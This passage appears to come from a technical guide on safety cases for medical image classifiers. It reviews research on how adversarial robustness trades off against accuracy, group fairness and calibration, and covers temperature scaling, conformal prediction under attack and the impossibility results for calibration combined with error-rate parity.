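| Benchmark and attack limit | Clean accuracy, defended | Accuracy under attack, defended | Clean accuracy against same design, undefended | Clean accuracy against best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
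| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points | −12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points | −29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

Comparing models of the same design gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, although exact matches exist for only 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models and 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models. For ImageNet, this comparison may understate the reduction because some of Bunzel's reference figures come from an older training recipe. The last column is closer to the accuracy a buyer gives up, since a buyer who doesn't need the defence could choose the best model available.

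The cost varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, the defended model with the best clean accuracy came within 4.3 points of the best undefended one, by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Developers can also adjust how much they pay. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, minimises

loss on the clean input + β × (change in the model's output under attack),

and a larger β buys more robustness. With β set to 6, Zhi and colleagues measured 82.4% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 49.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.8% and 47.0% for standard adversarial training.

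Tsipras and colleagues' example proves that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for some data, but it doesn't show that this is true of photographs or X-rays. A developer therefore can't use it to excuse a weak result, but can cite measurements like Bunzel's, which show that a sizeable loss of accuracy is normal. The developer should also report the undefended model's accuracy next to the defended one's.

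### Why some classes lose more

An attack succeeds when it moves an input across the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another, so inputs close to a boundary are the easiest to attack. In Zhi and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 71.9% of attacked ship images but only 21.2% of attacked cat images. Cats look like dogs, and to a network they also resemble deer and birds, so a small change to the image is often enough to change the answer. Few other classes resemble ships. The training data contained as many cat images as ship images, so a shortage of cats can't explain the difference.

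Standard adversarial training does nothing about this because it minimises the average loss, and a gain on ships counts as much as a gain on cats. Zhi and colleagues' remedy, CODAT (other researchers call it CODA), gives more weight to the classes with the highest attacked loss. It minimises

mean of the class losses + √(η × variance of the class losses),

where η controls how far the weights may depart from equality. Suppose three classes have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and η is 0.5. The formula then gives them weights of about 4%, 33% and 62%.

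| CIFAR-10 | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 65.4% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| WAT, an earlier remedy | 80.1% | 65.2% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 66.4% | 46.6% | 32.3% |

CODAT raises accuracy on the worst class under attack by 13.5 points and lowers average clean accuracy by about 3 points. WAT had already achieved most of that improvement, and the model still misclassifies two-thirds of attacked images in the worst class. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image, since each class has only 100 test images.

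*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) describes a way to find weak classes in a finished model without attacking it. For each image, the method calculates a margin by taking the model's score for the right class, subtracting its highest score for any other class, and multiplying by √(π/2). Negative results count as zero. A large margin means that only a large change to the image can alter the model's answer. The method then averages the margins by class. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models, and two of five ImageNet models had a class with an average margin of 0.000.

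Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the gap between the best and worst class grows with the average score. Their figures also support a more favorable reading. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap (0.11) scores 0.047 on its worst class, while the model with the largest gap (0.43) scores 0.218, so anyone concerned with the worst-protected class would prefer the models with larger gaps. Among the ImageNet models, relative inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, falls from 0.45 to 0.30 as accuracy under attack rises.

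The scores need some caution too. Those two CIFAR-10 models have almost the same accuracy under attack, 73.7% and 72.9%, but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488. The score evidently depends on how confident a model is as well as how robust it is. Rescaling the confidence raises the scores' rank correlation with measured robustness from 0.66 to 0.87. In practice, the audit is more useful for finding the weak classes within one model than for comparing models.

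### Groups of people

In papers on "robust fairness", fairness often means equality between output classes (the answers a model can give) rather than between groups of people. A model can have either kind of disparity without the other. An X-ray triage tool with the output classes "collapsed lung" and "normal" has a class disparity if it recognises one better than the other, and a group disparity if, for example, it misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men.

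The literature often confuses differences between output classes with differences between groups of people. *FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training increases bias against minority groups, but that paper compared output classes. *FairSAM* itself does compare groups of people. It measures how much accuracy each of two groups loses when noise, fog or blur corrupts the images, and takes the difference. Its training method reduces this difference on two collections of face photographs. However, the difference is an incomplete safety measure because it ignores how accurate the model was for each group before the corruption. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% for men and from 70% to 60% for women, the difference is zero, even though the model is still 20 percentage points less accurate for women.

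Conversely, enforcing parity can make a model easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple case in which a model chooses a boundary to separate two equally large groups on a line, one more spread out than the other. The table applies the paper's formulas to invented values. The tighter group has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the more spread-out group has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker can move anyone by 0.2.

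| Boundary chosen for | Position | Error, tight group | Error, spread-out group | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| Equal error | −0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Robustness | 0.39 | 8.2% | 38.1% | 23.1% | 26.8% |

Equalising the errors requires moving the boundary into the dense part of the more tightly clustered group, where an attacker could change how many people are classified. Improving robustness requires moving it in the opposite direction. Tran and colleagues report the same pattern in neural networks that estimate age from photographs of faces.

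The averages do not show which group benefits. Under attack, moving from the most accurate boundary to the equal-error one raises the tight group's error from 15% to 32% but lowers the spread-out group's from 39% to 29%. The parity constraint was meant to help the spread-out group, and it does so even under attack. Real groups are more complicated because each contains both sick and healthy people. If a developer gives a small group more weight to catch more of its sick members, the boundary may move closer to its healthy members, making it easier for an attack to push them across.

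### Adversarial training with a parity budget

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, combined robustness and parity between men and women in a single training procedure. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, without giving either model the person's sex. The data came from Adult Income, a benchmark of 45,222 records from an old US census survey. The attacker could change six numerical entries, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations (about four years for age), but not categories such as occupation.

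The parity requirement is a budget, τ:

(average predicted probability for men − average for women)² ≤ τ.

Rivas and Frank tried five budgets from 0.005 to 0.025. The middle budget, 0.015, allows a gap of √0.015, about 12 percentage points, between the average probabilities on attacked training data. After each pass through the data, the procedure increases the penalty if the gap is still too wide. The results below are based on final yes-or-no predictions, which the budget doesn't directly limit. Each cell gives the clean result, then the result under the strongest attack, both averaged over three runs. Gaps are men minus women, in percentage points.

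| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Ordinary | 76.5% / 64.1% | 19.0 / 23.9 | +12.2 / +14.0 |
| Logistic | Adversarial | 74.0% / 71.9% | 18.5 / 19.2 | +17.3 / +16.1 |
| Logistic | Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 69.1% / 67.3% | 9.1 / 9.2 | −3.0 / −2.7 |
| Network | Ordinary | 78.3% / 62.8% | 18.6 / 24.2 | +8.0 / +6.4 |
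| Network | Adversarial | 77.5% / 74.2% | 18.3 / 18.9 | +8.7 / +9.9 |
| Network | Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 74.3% / 71.1% | 10.0 / 9.6 | −8.7 / −9.8 |

Attacks on the ordinary models reduced accuracy and widened the gap in positive predictions by about 5 points. Adversarial training prevented most of both effects but left the original gap almost unchanged. The budget then roughly halved the gap. Under attack, it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for the logistic model and 3.1 for the network, compared with adversarial training alone. Without an attack, the fairer comparison is with the ordinary models, and robustness and parity together lowered balanced accuracy by 7.3 points for the logistic model and 4.0 for the network.

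Tighter budgets lowered accuracy more. With a budget of 0.005, the logistic model's gap under attack shrank to 0.25 points, but its balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%, where guessing would score 50%. The undefended model scored 64.1% under the same attack.

The budget also reversed which group the models served better. Before it, they recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women. At the tightest budget, the true-positive rate under attack was about 20 points higher for women in the logistic model and 22.5 points higher in the network. Rivas and Frank explain this with an identity. Write π for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true- and false-positive rates, and use m for men and w for women. Then

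gap in positive predictions = π_m × (TPR_m − TPR_w) + (1 − π_m) × (FPR_m − FPR_w) + (π_m − π_w) × (TPR_w − FPR_w).

The last term matters most here. About 31% of the men in the data and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. Suppose a model finds 60% of high earners and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, among both men and women. Because the error rates are equal, the first two terms are zero, but the last is 0.20 × 0.55, which leaves a gap of 11 points. The only way to reduce the gap further without making the model less accurate for women is to favour women in one of the error rates. The reversal in the experiment occurs at roughly this gap.

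The exact point is uncertain because the logistic model's −2.7 has a standard deviation of 5.1 across the three runs, and only 18 of the 24 individual sequences of budgets reversed at all. How the gap closed is clearer. On clean data, the 0.015 budget reduced the logistic model's true-positive rate by 15.8 points for men and raised it by 4.5 points for women. If a positive prediction meant "collapsed lung", the tool would make flagging rates more equal mostly by missing more sick men.

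This is a controlled study on income data, far from any safety-critical deployment, and its percentages won't carry over to X-rays. Rivas and Frank also didn't test a parity budget without adversarial training, so their results don't show whether parity reduces performance more in a robust model than in an ordinary one. Their training attack could move an entry by at most 0.1 standard deviations, a third of the strongest test attack, so better training might improve the trade-off. But the identity holds for any data, and a developer can use it to check whether a parity target is making error rates differ more between groups.

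### Robustness to attacks and reliance on shortcuts

A model that withstands attacks may still fail when the population its inputs come from changes. Earlier research found that adversarial training can make such failures worse by increasing the model's reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. One example is the chest drain visible in X-rays of collapsed lungs that have already been treated.

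Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse when training on attacked data reduces a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. In their simplified model, a core feature always matches the right answer and a spurious one matches it in, say, 95% of cases. They train a linear classifier, use it to create attacked data, train a second classifier on those data, and test it where the spurious feature doesn't help. When the spurious feature's association with the right answer is moderate, attacks that limit the change to each input separately usually reduce reliance on that feature. When the association is very strong, these attacks still help if the core feature is easier to recognise, but otherwise they can do harm.

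If the same holds for X-rays, drains are worrying because they are probably easier to see than a small collapsed lung. But Wang and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data, so to check this, a hospital would have to compare results on X-rays with and without drains, before and after adversarial training.

### Parity at another hospital

In medicine, using a model at a new hospital is a more common problem than an attack on the model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They varied the diagnosis, the training method and the demographic attribute they tried to correct for, then tested the models on a combined set of X-rays from five other collections, gathered in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

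Networks can recognise a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray, and may use them as shortcuts. If enlarged hearts are common among old patients in the training data, a model can raise its estimate whenever a chest looks old, and will then tend to miss enlarged hearts in the young. To measure how much demographic information a model had absorbed, Yang and colleagues froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. Models whose features contained more of this information also had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For age and the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. We would expect this pattern if the models used the information, but it doesn't prove that they did.

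On new X-rays from Boston, an ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Methods that focus training on the worst-served group, or that remove demographic information from the features, closed the gap with little change in AUC. But for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration between groups, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85 depending on the attribute. Average precision and F1 also got worse. A developer who reported only AUC and the parity gap would miss these problems.

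The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were reliably more accurate elsewhere. But in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. One model trained on Californian films wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate, but in Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

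This is a serious problem for a safety case, because a parity result from the developer's hospital may be weak evidence of parity at the buyer's. Yang and colleagues found that, across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, picking the model whose features revealed the least about demographics gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. A plausible reason is that links between demographics and disease differ from place to place, so a model that doesn't use them has fewer ways to fail at a new hospital.

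Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, had more success by changing the training data. They trained an image generator on medical images and used it to produce extra examples, in some tests with equal numbers from each group. They then trained the diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together. For chest X-rays, they trained on images from California and tested on images from Maryland. Average AUC over five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%.

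Ktena and colleagues' results for skin images are larger but harder to interpret. When the training set had at most 100 images from the under-represented sex, adding synthetic images raised sensitivity to high-risk conditions such as melanoma by 63.5% on Australian patients. The researchers had removed images to create that shortage, so the baseline was unusually weak. They had also given the generator unlabelled images from the Australian population, which a developer may not have for a new hospital. On lymph node slides, synthetic images combined with colour changes improved accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% over a model trained with neither, but by only 3.2% over a model trained with colour changes alone.

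Simple image distortions can also improve parity. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, stretched and warped chest X-rays during training, which made demographics harder for the model to recognise. Gaps in error rate shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The improvements were modest, but the method takes little extra work and doesn't require knowing the patients' demographics.

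Ktena and colleagues' findings are compatible with Yang and colleagues'. Synthetic images narrowed the gaps on average in the places tested, but parity at one hospital can still be a poor predictor of parity at another. The study of pretraining on synthetic X-rays described earlier also found smaller gaps on average.

*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the patient's hospital or group to determine which parts of a network process the image. The network outlines organs, tumours and treatment areas, and its accuracy is measured by how much its outlines overlap with an expert's. The method reduced the gap in average overlap between institutions by up to 30.7% compared with the best earlier model. It also improved results for poorly served patients within each group, whose results a group average can hide. But for prostate images, the test patients came from the same institutions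 as the training patients, and the network has no specific settings for a hospital it has never encountered.

A buyer therefore still has to measure parity locally, which takes a lot of films. If a tool catches about 90% of collapsed lungs, a hospital needs about 280 films of collapsed lungs for each sex to estimate the difference in sensitivity between men and women to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In the Boston collection, 3.4% of films show a collapsed lung, so at that rate the hospital would have to collect about 8,100 films for each sex.

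## Robustness against calibration

Adversarial training makes a model's predictions less extreme. This corrects overconfidence, but it can leave a cautious model badly underconfident. Whether robustness and calibration conflict therefore depends a lot on the starting model.

### How training against attacks changes confidence

The usual training loss for one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model has confidence c in a batch of predictions, of which a share a are right. The average loss is

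−a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c),

which is lowest when c equals a. An ordinary network eventually gets nearly all its training images right, so it can keep lowering the loss by pushing c towards 100%, even though it will make mistakes on new images. In adversarial training, the network keeps getting some attacked images wrong, and confident mistakes are expensive, so c stays lower. The same network is right more often on clean images, and its confidence may not rise enough to match.

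*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained models of the same designs. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the average calibration error was 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the conventional ones. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. Under a multi-step attack, the conventional models were even more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones.

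The 0.67 figure can't be an ordinary ECE. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, and undefended CIFAR-10 models typically get only about 5% of images wrong. Grabinski and colleagues define a family of calibration errors, some of which give extra weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, and they may have used one of those. The robust models still did better on the same measure, but the conventional models' confidence was not off by 67 percentage points on average.

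Hesse and colleagues reproduced the finding on ImageNet with three networks from the ResNet family, an older convolutional design. The average ECE was 0.27 for the standard versions and 0.09 for the robust ones. In 11 pairs of more varied models, they saw a weak trend in the other direction, from 0.0056 for standard models to 0.0068 for robust ones. A difference that large would appear by chance up to one time in five if adversarial training had no effect.

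The two pairs of numbers are on different scales. The second pair combines ECE with an error averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and that error is tiny because a model gives most classes a probability near zero. So 0.0068 doesn't mean those robust models were better calibrated than the ones that scored 0.09.

Both results can hold if the standard models started with different calibration errors. If adversarial training lowers confidence by 10 points relative to accuracy, a model that was overconfident by 12 points becomes overconfident by 2, while one that was underconfident by 5 points becomes underconfident by 15. Six of the 11 standard models in the broader comparison were ConvNeXts, a newer convolutional design, and a ConvNeXt was underconfident without adversarial training in separate tests described below. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly on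 these 11 pairs, and ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, but it can still cause harm. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial training corrects overconfident mistakes but neglects correct answers given with too little confidence. A driving system that has low confidence in a correctly read road sign may react late. A triage tool that has low confidence in its correct answers sends more films for urgent review, which delays review for the patients who need it.

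### Temperature scaling

A developer can often correct confidence after training with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score z for each possible answer by the same number T before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T).

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average −ln(p) on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Changing T never changes the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

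With two possible answers, confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 95%. If such predictions are right only 82% of the time, setting T to 2 corrects this by reducing the gap to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. The table shows what happens when this model and an underconfident one are used at a new hospital, where both are less accurate but produce the same raw scores. All the numbers are invented.

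| | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the higher score | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Confidence before correction | 95% | 82% |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 82% | 95% |
| Fitted T | 2 | 0.5 |
| Confidence after correction | 82% | 95% |
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 65% | 82% |
| Error there without correction | 30 points | 0 points |
| Error there with correction | 17 points | 13 points |

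The old correction still reduces the first model's overconfidence, but not enough. It makes the second model's calibration worse, because that model's lower, uncorrected confidence happened to suit the new hospital. With labelled films from the new hospital, the developer could refit T, and a value of about 4.8 would lower the first model's confidence to 65%. Without them, the developer can't determine the right value from the old data.

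Both outcomes occur in real models. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for conventionally trained networks and tested them on corrupted images. ECE fell from 41% to 13% on CIFAR-100-C but rose from 26% to 36% on Tiny-ImageNet-C. The correction fitted on Stanford X-rays, described earlier, raised confidence in wrong answers on Boston X-rays, as a T below 1 would.

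Temperature scaling can also expose a misleading robustness test. When a model is extremely confident, its loss hardly responds to small changes in the input, so an attack that relies on that response can fail even though the model is easy to fool. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that temperature scaling alone significantly reduced the measured robustness of overconfident models, including some adversarially trained ones. Testers should therefore also run the attack with the scores rescaled, since a real attacker could do the same.

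### Newer networks and underconfidence

Until recently, researchers expected neural networks to be overconfident, and more so on shifted data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found a different pattern in three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. It compared them with three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Ninety-five of these versions used 19 types of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. The other two contained new photographs, one set gathered in the same way as the original and the other chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

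On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

Under shift, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on the photographs gathered in the same way as the originals, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks' ECE fell because their accuracy dropped towards their confidence, as it did for the underconfident model in the table, and not because their confidence had become better at separating correct predictions from mistakes.

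Correcting confidence for familiar images sometimes worsened calibration on other images. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest severity of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on the similar photographs but worsened it on the ones chosen to fool a ResNet. The newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones after correction, so Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling where reliable confidence matters.

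This comparison of six networks doesn't isolate the cause, because the newer networks differ from the older ones in design, pretraining and the methods used to prevent overfitting. Pretraining on a larger collection of images can't be the whole explanation, since the Vision Transformer had that too.

The pattern also did not hold in medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasound, skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four image types. When the researchers corrupted the skin photographs, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, in both new and old designs. A developer of X-ray software therefore can't assume that a newer network's confidence will match its accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital.

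### Calibration as a constraint during training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues try to keep a model's confidence accurate while training it to withstand distribution shift, rather than correcting its confidence afterwards. Their method blurs away fine detail in a random share of the training images, much as heavy JPEG compression does. Fine detail often changes between cameras or hospitals, so a model that relies less on it should cope better with such changes. But some of the detail is useful, and a model trained this way becomes underconfident on familiar images.

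To prevent this, each training step computes two gradients. (A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way.) The main gradient, g, comes from the classification loss on all the images. The other, h, comes from a calibration loss on the unblurred images only. If g · h is zero or more, following g doesn't increase the calibration loss, and the step goes ahead. If g · h is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces g with

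g − (g · h / |h|²) × h.

For example, if g is (3, −1) and h is (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The step keeps everything in g except the part that would have worsened calibration. This protection is exact only for very small steps. It also applies only to calibration on the training images, so it doesn't guarantee good calibration on new ones.

These are ECEs for versions of the method, in percent:

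| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring only | 11.5 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Gradient correction only | 2.2 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| Both losses added with a weight | 1.7 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| Full method | 0.7 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 10.5 |

Blurring alone helps on corrupted images but damages calibration on clean ones. The full method avoids most of that damage. Adding the two losses does nearly as well, and slightly better on clean CIFAR-100 images, but the developer then has to choose how to weight them.

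The method also improved calibration on lymph-node slides from a hospital whose slides were not in the training data. ECE was 12.2% with ordinary training and 2.4% with the full method. Most of this gain probably came from the method's classification loss, which gave 2.7% on its own. With one small transformer, the method lowered ECE on these slides from 16.3% to 10.1% but also lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 76.0%, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the less calibrated model.

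### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need the model's confidence to be accurate. It uses held-out cases to find how unsure the model can be about the right answer, and then outputs every answer that passes the same test. The common "split" version works like this:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in training, and chooses an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%.
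2. For each case, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold, q.
4. For a new case, it outputs every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 19 held-out X-rays and an α of 10%, q is the 18th-lowest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the model gives a new film 60% for pneumonia, 25% for fluid, 10% for a tumour and 5% for no disease. The set then contains pneumonia and fluid.

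The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the new film is of the same sort as the 19 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The set misses the right diagnosis only if the score is in one of the top two places, which happens 10% of the time. The 90% coverage is an average over all films, so it may be lower for some groups of patients.

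All of this assumes that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A new scanner can violate that assumption. If 30% of its films have scores above 0.85, the sets will miss the right diagnosis for 30% of them, and the software will give no sign of it. An attacker can violate the assumption deliberately, in the example by pushing the probability of pneumonia from 60% to below 15%. Cresswell notes that an attacker can also leave the right answer in the set but add so many wrong ones that the set is useless.

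### Prediction sets under attack

One defence is to attack the held-out cases too, so that they resemble the cases the system will meet. This raises the threshold and restores coverage, but it makes an undefended model's prediction sets extremely large. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested three conformal methods on undefended networks. On clean images, the average set contained 1.03 of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 2.39 of the 100 in CIFAR-100. Under attack, coverage was good, but the sets contained nearly every class.

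Adversarial training makes prediction sets usable again under attack. Under AutoAttack, sets from adversarially trained networks contained the right answer 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100, and averaged 2.54 and 14.29 classes. These sets are much smaller than those an undefended network produces under attack, but much larger than those it produces on clean images. Cresswell adds that adversarial training enlarges the sets even for clean inputs.

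A model can be more accurate under attack and still produce larger prediction sets. MART, a variant of adversarial training, had higher accuracy under attack than the standard method on all four of Liu and colleagues' datasets, but also larger sets on all four. They conclude that improved variants often enlarge the sets, though TRADES, the other variant they tested, produced smaller sets on three of the four. Their remedy includes a penalty for spreading probability over many answers. This penalty shrinks the sets by making predictions more extreme again, so a developer who also shows users the model's confidence would need to recheck its calibration.

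All of this assumes that the developer knows how strong the attack will be. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the developer is wrong. They varied the attack's strength separately in training, on the held-out cases and in testing. Their theory, which applies to small attacks, predicts that a stronger attack on the held-out cases raises coverage, and that coverage stays close to the target over a range of test attacks around the expected strength.

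The table gives their results for a transformer on CIFAR-10, with a target of 90% and held-out images attacked at 8/255.

| Attack in training | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Average set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
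| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The first three rows behave roughly as the theory predicts. Coverage stays near the target when the guess is slightly wrong, and adversarial training cuts the average set from about eight classes to fewer than three. A developer can also add a margin by using a stronger attack on the held-out images. For the network trained at 4/255, increasing that attack from 8/255 to 16/255 raised coverage against a test attack of 10/255 from 89.4% to 93.7%, but enlarged the average set from 4.4 classes to 5.3.

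In the last two rows, coverage collapses when the test attack is weaker than expected. These rows don't agree with the theory, although Qian and Xing say that their results do. The likely cause is their single-step attack. Networks trained against such attacks can learn to recognise traces of the attack itself, and a weaker attack leaves fewer traces. The small sets in these rows support this explanation. They contain the right answer about 90% of the time with little more than one class each, whereas Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks got only about 48% of CIFAR-10 images right under the much stronger AutoAttack.

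The weakest test attack was 2/255, so the table doesn't include unattacked images. Coverage on those could be even lower for the last two rows. Most systems receive far more unattacked inputs than attacked ones. A developer who tested only at the expected attack strength would have reported 90% coverage and missed the problem.

### Stating a calibration claim

"The model is well calibrated" is too vague for a safety case. A usable claim for the Singapore clinic might be that, on films from its present X-ray machines and with T fixed at 1.4, the software's ECE is at most 0.03 and no more than 1% of films with a collapsed lung receive a probability of disease below 5% (the numbers are invented). The second limit is needed because the software can make confident mistakes even when its ECE is low. If the safety case covers attacks, the claim should also name the type of attack and the range of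 strengths tested, starting from zero.

Conformal prediction needs the same treatment, even though its guarantee is a theorem. The developer has to show that the held-out films resemble the ones the clinic will see, and an obvious defeater is "Unless the clinic replaces its scanner". Checking coverage after such a change takes fairly few labelled films. With 400 new ones, the clinic can estimate a coverage of around 90% to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If coverage has fallen, the clinic can use the same films to set a new threshold, but it then needs a fresh sample to test it.

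## Calibration against group parity

When a disease is more common in one group of patients than in another, an imperfect model can't give calibrated probabilities for both groups and also have the same error rates in both. Better training can reduce this conflict, but only perfect prediction would remove it.

### The impossibility result

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a model that gives each person a probability of having some condition. They set three requirements:

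- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in each group.
- People who don't have it get the same average score in each group.

They proved that all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Take a group of N people, k of whom are ill. If 50 of them get a score of 20%, calibration means that 10 of the 50 are ill, and the 50 scores also add up to 50 × 0.2 = 10. The same goes for every other score, so all the scores in the group add up to k. Now let x be the average score of the healthy people and y the average score of the ill. Adding up the scores this way gives

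(N − k)x + ky = k.

With p = k/N as the base rate, this becomes

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of ill people. If the scores are calibrated, x is 0.25 × (1 − y) in a group with a base rate of 20% and 0.111 × (1 − y) in a group with a base rate of 10%. The two groups can have the same x and the same y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every ill person scores 100% and every healthy person 0%.

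If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the requirements are compatible. The model may still fail to meet them if it recognises illness better in one group.

The same equation gives the size of the conflict. If ill patients' scores average 60% in both groups, healthy patients' scores average 10% in the first group and 4.4% in the second. If a better model raises the ill patients' average to 90%, the healthy patients' averages fall to 2.5% and 1.1%, a gap that may be too small to matter.

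Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a matching result for yes-or-no predictions. With FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 80% in both groups:

| Base rate | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
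| 20% | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.9 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.9 | 2.5% |

A sample of 1,000 patients from the first group contains 200 ill people, as does a sample of 2,000 from the second. In each sample, the model finds 180 of the ill people and raises 45 false alarms. But those false alarms are spread among 800 healthy people in the first sample and 1,800 in the second.

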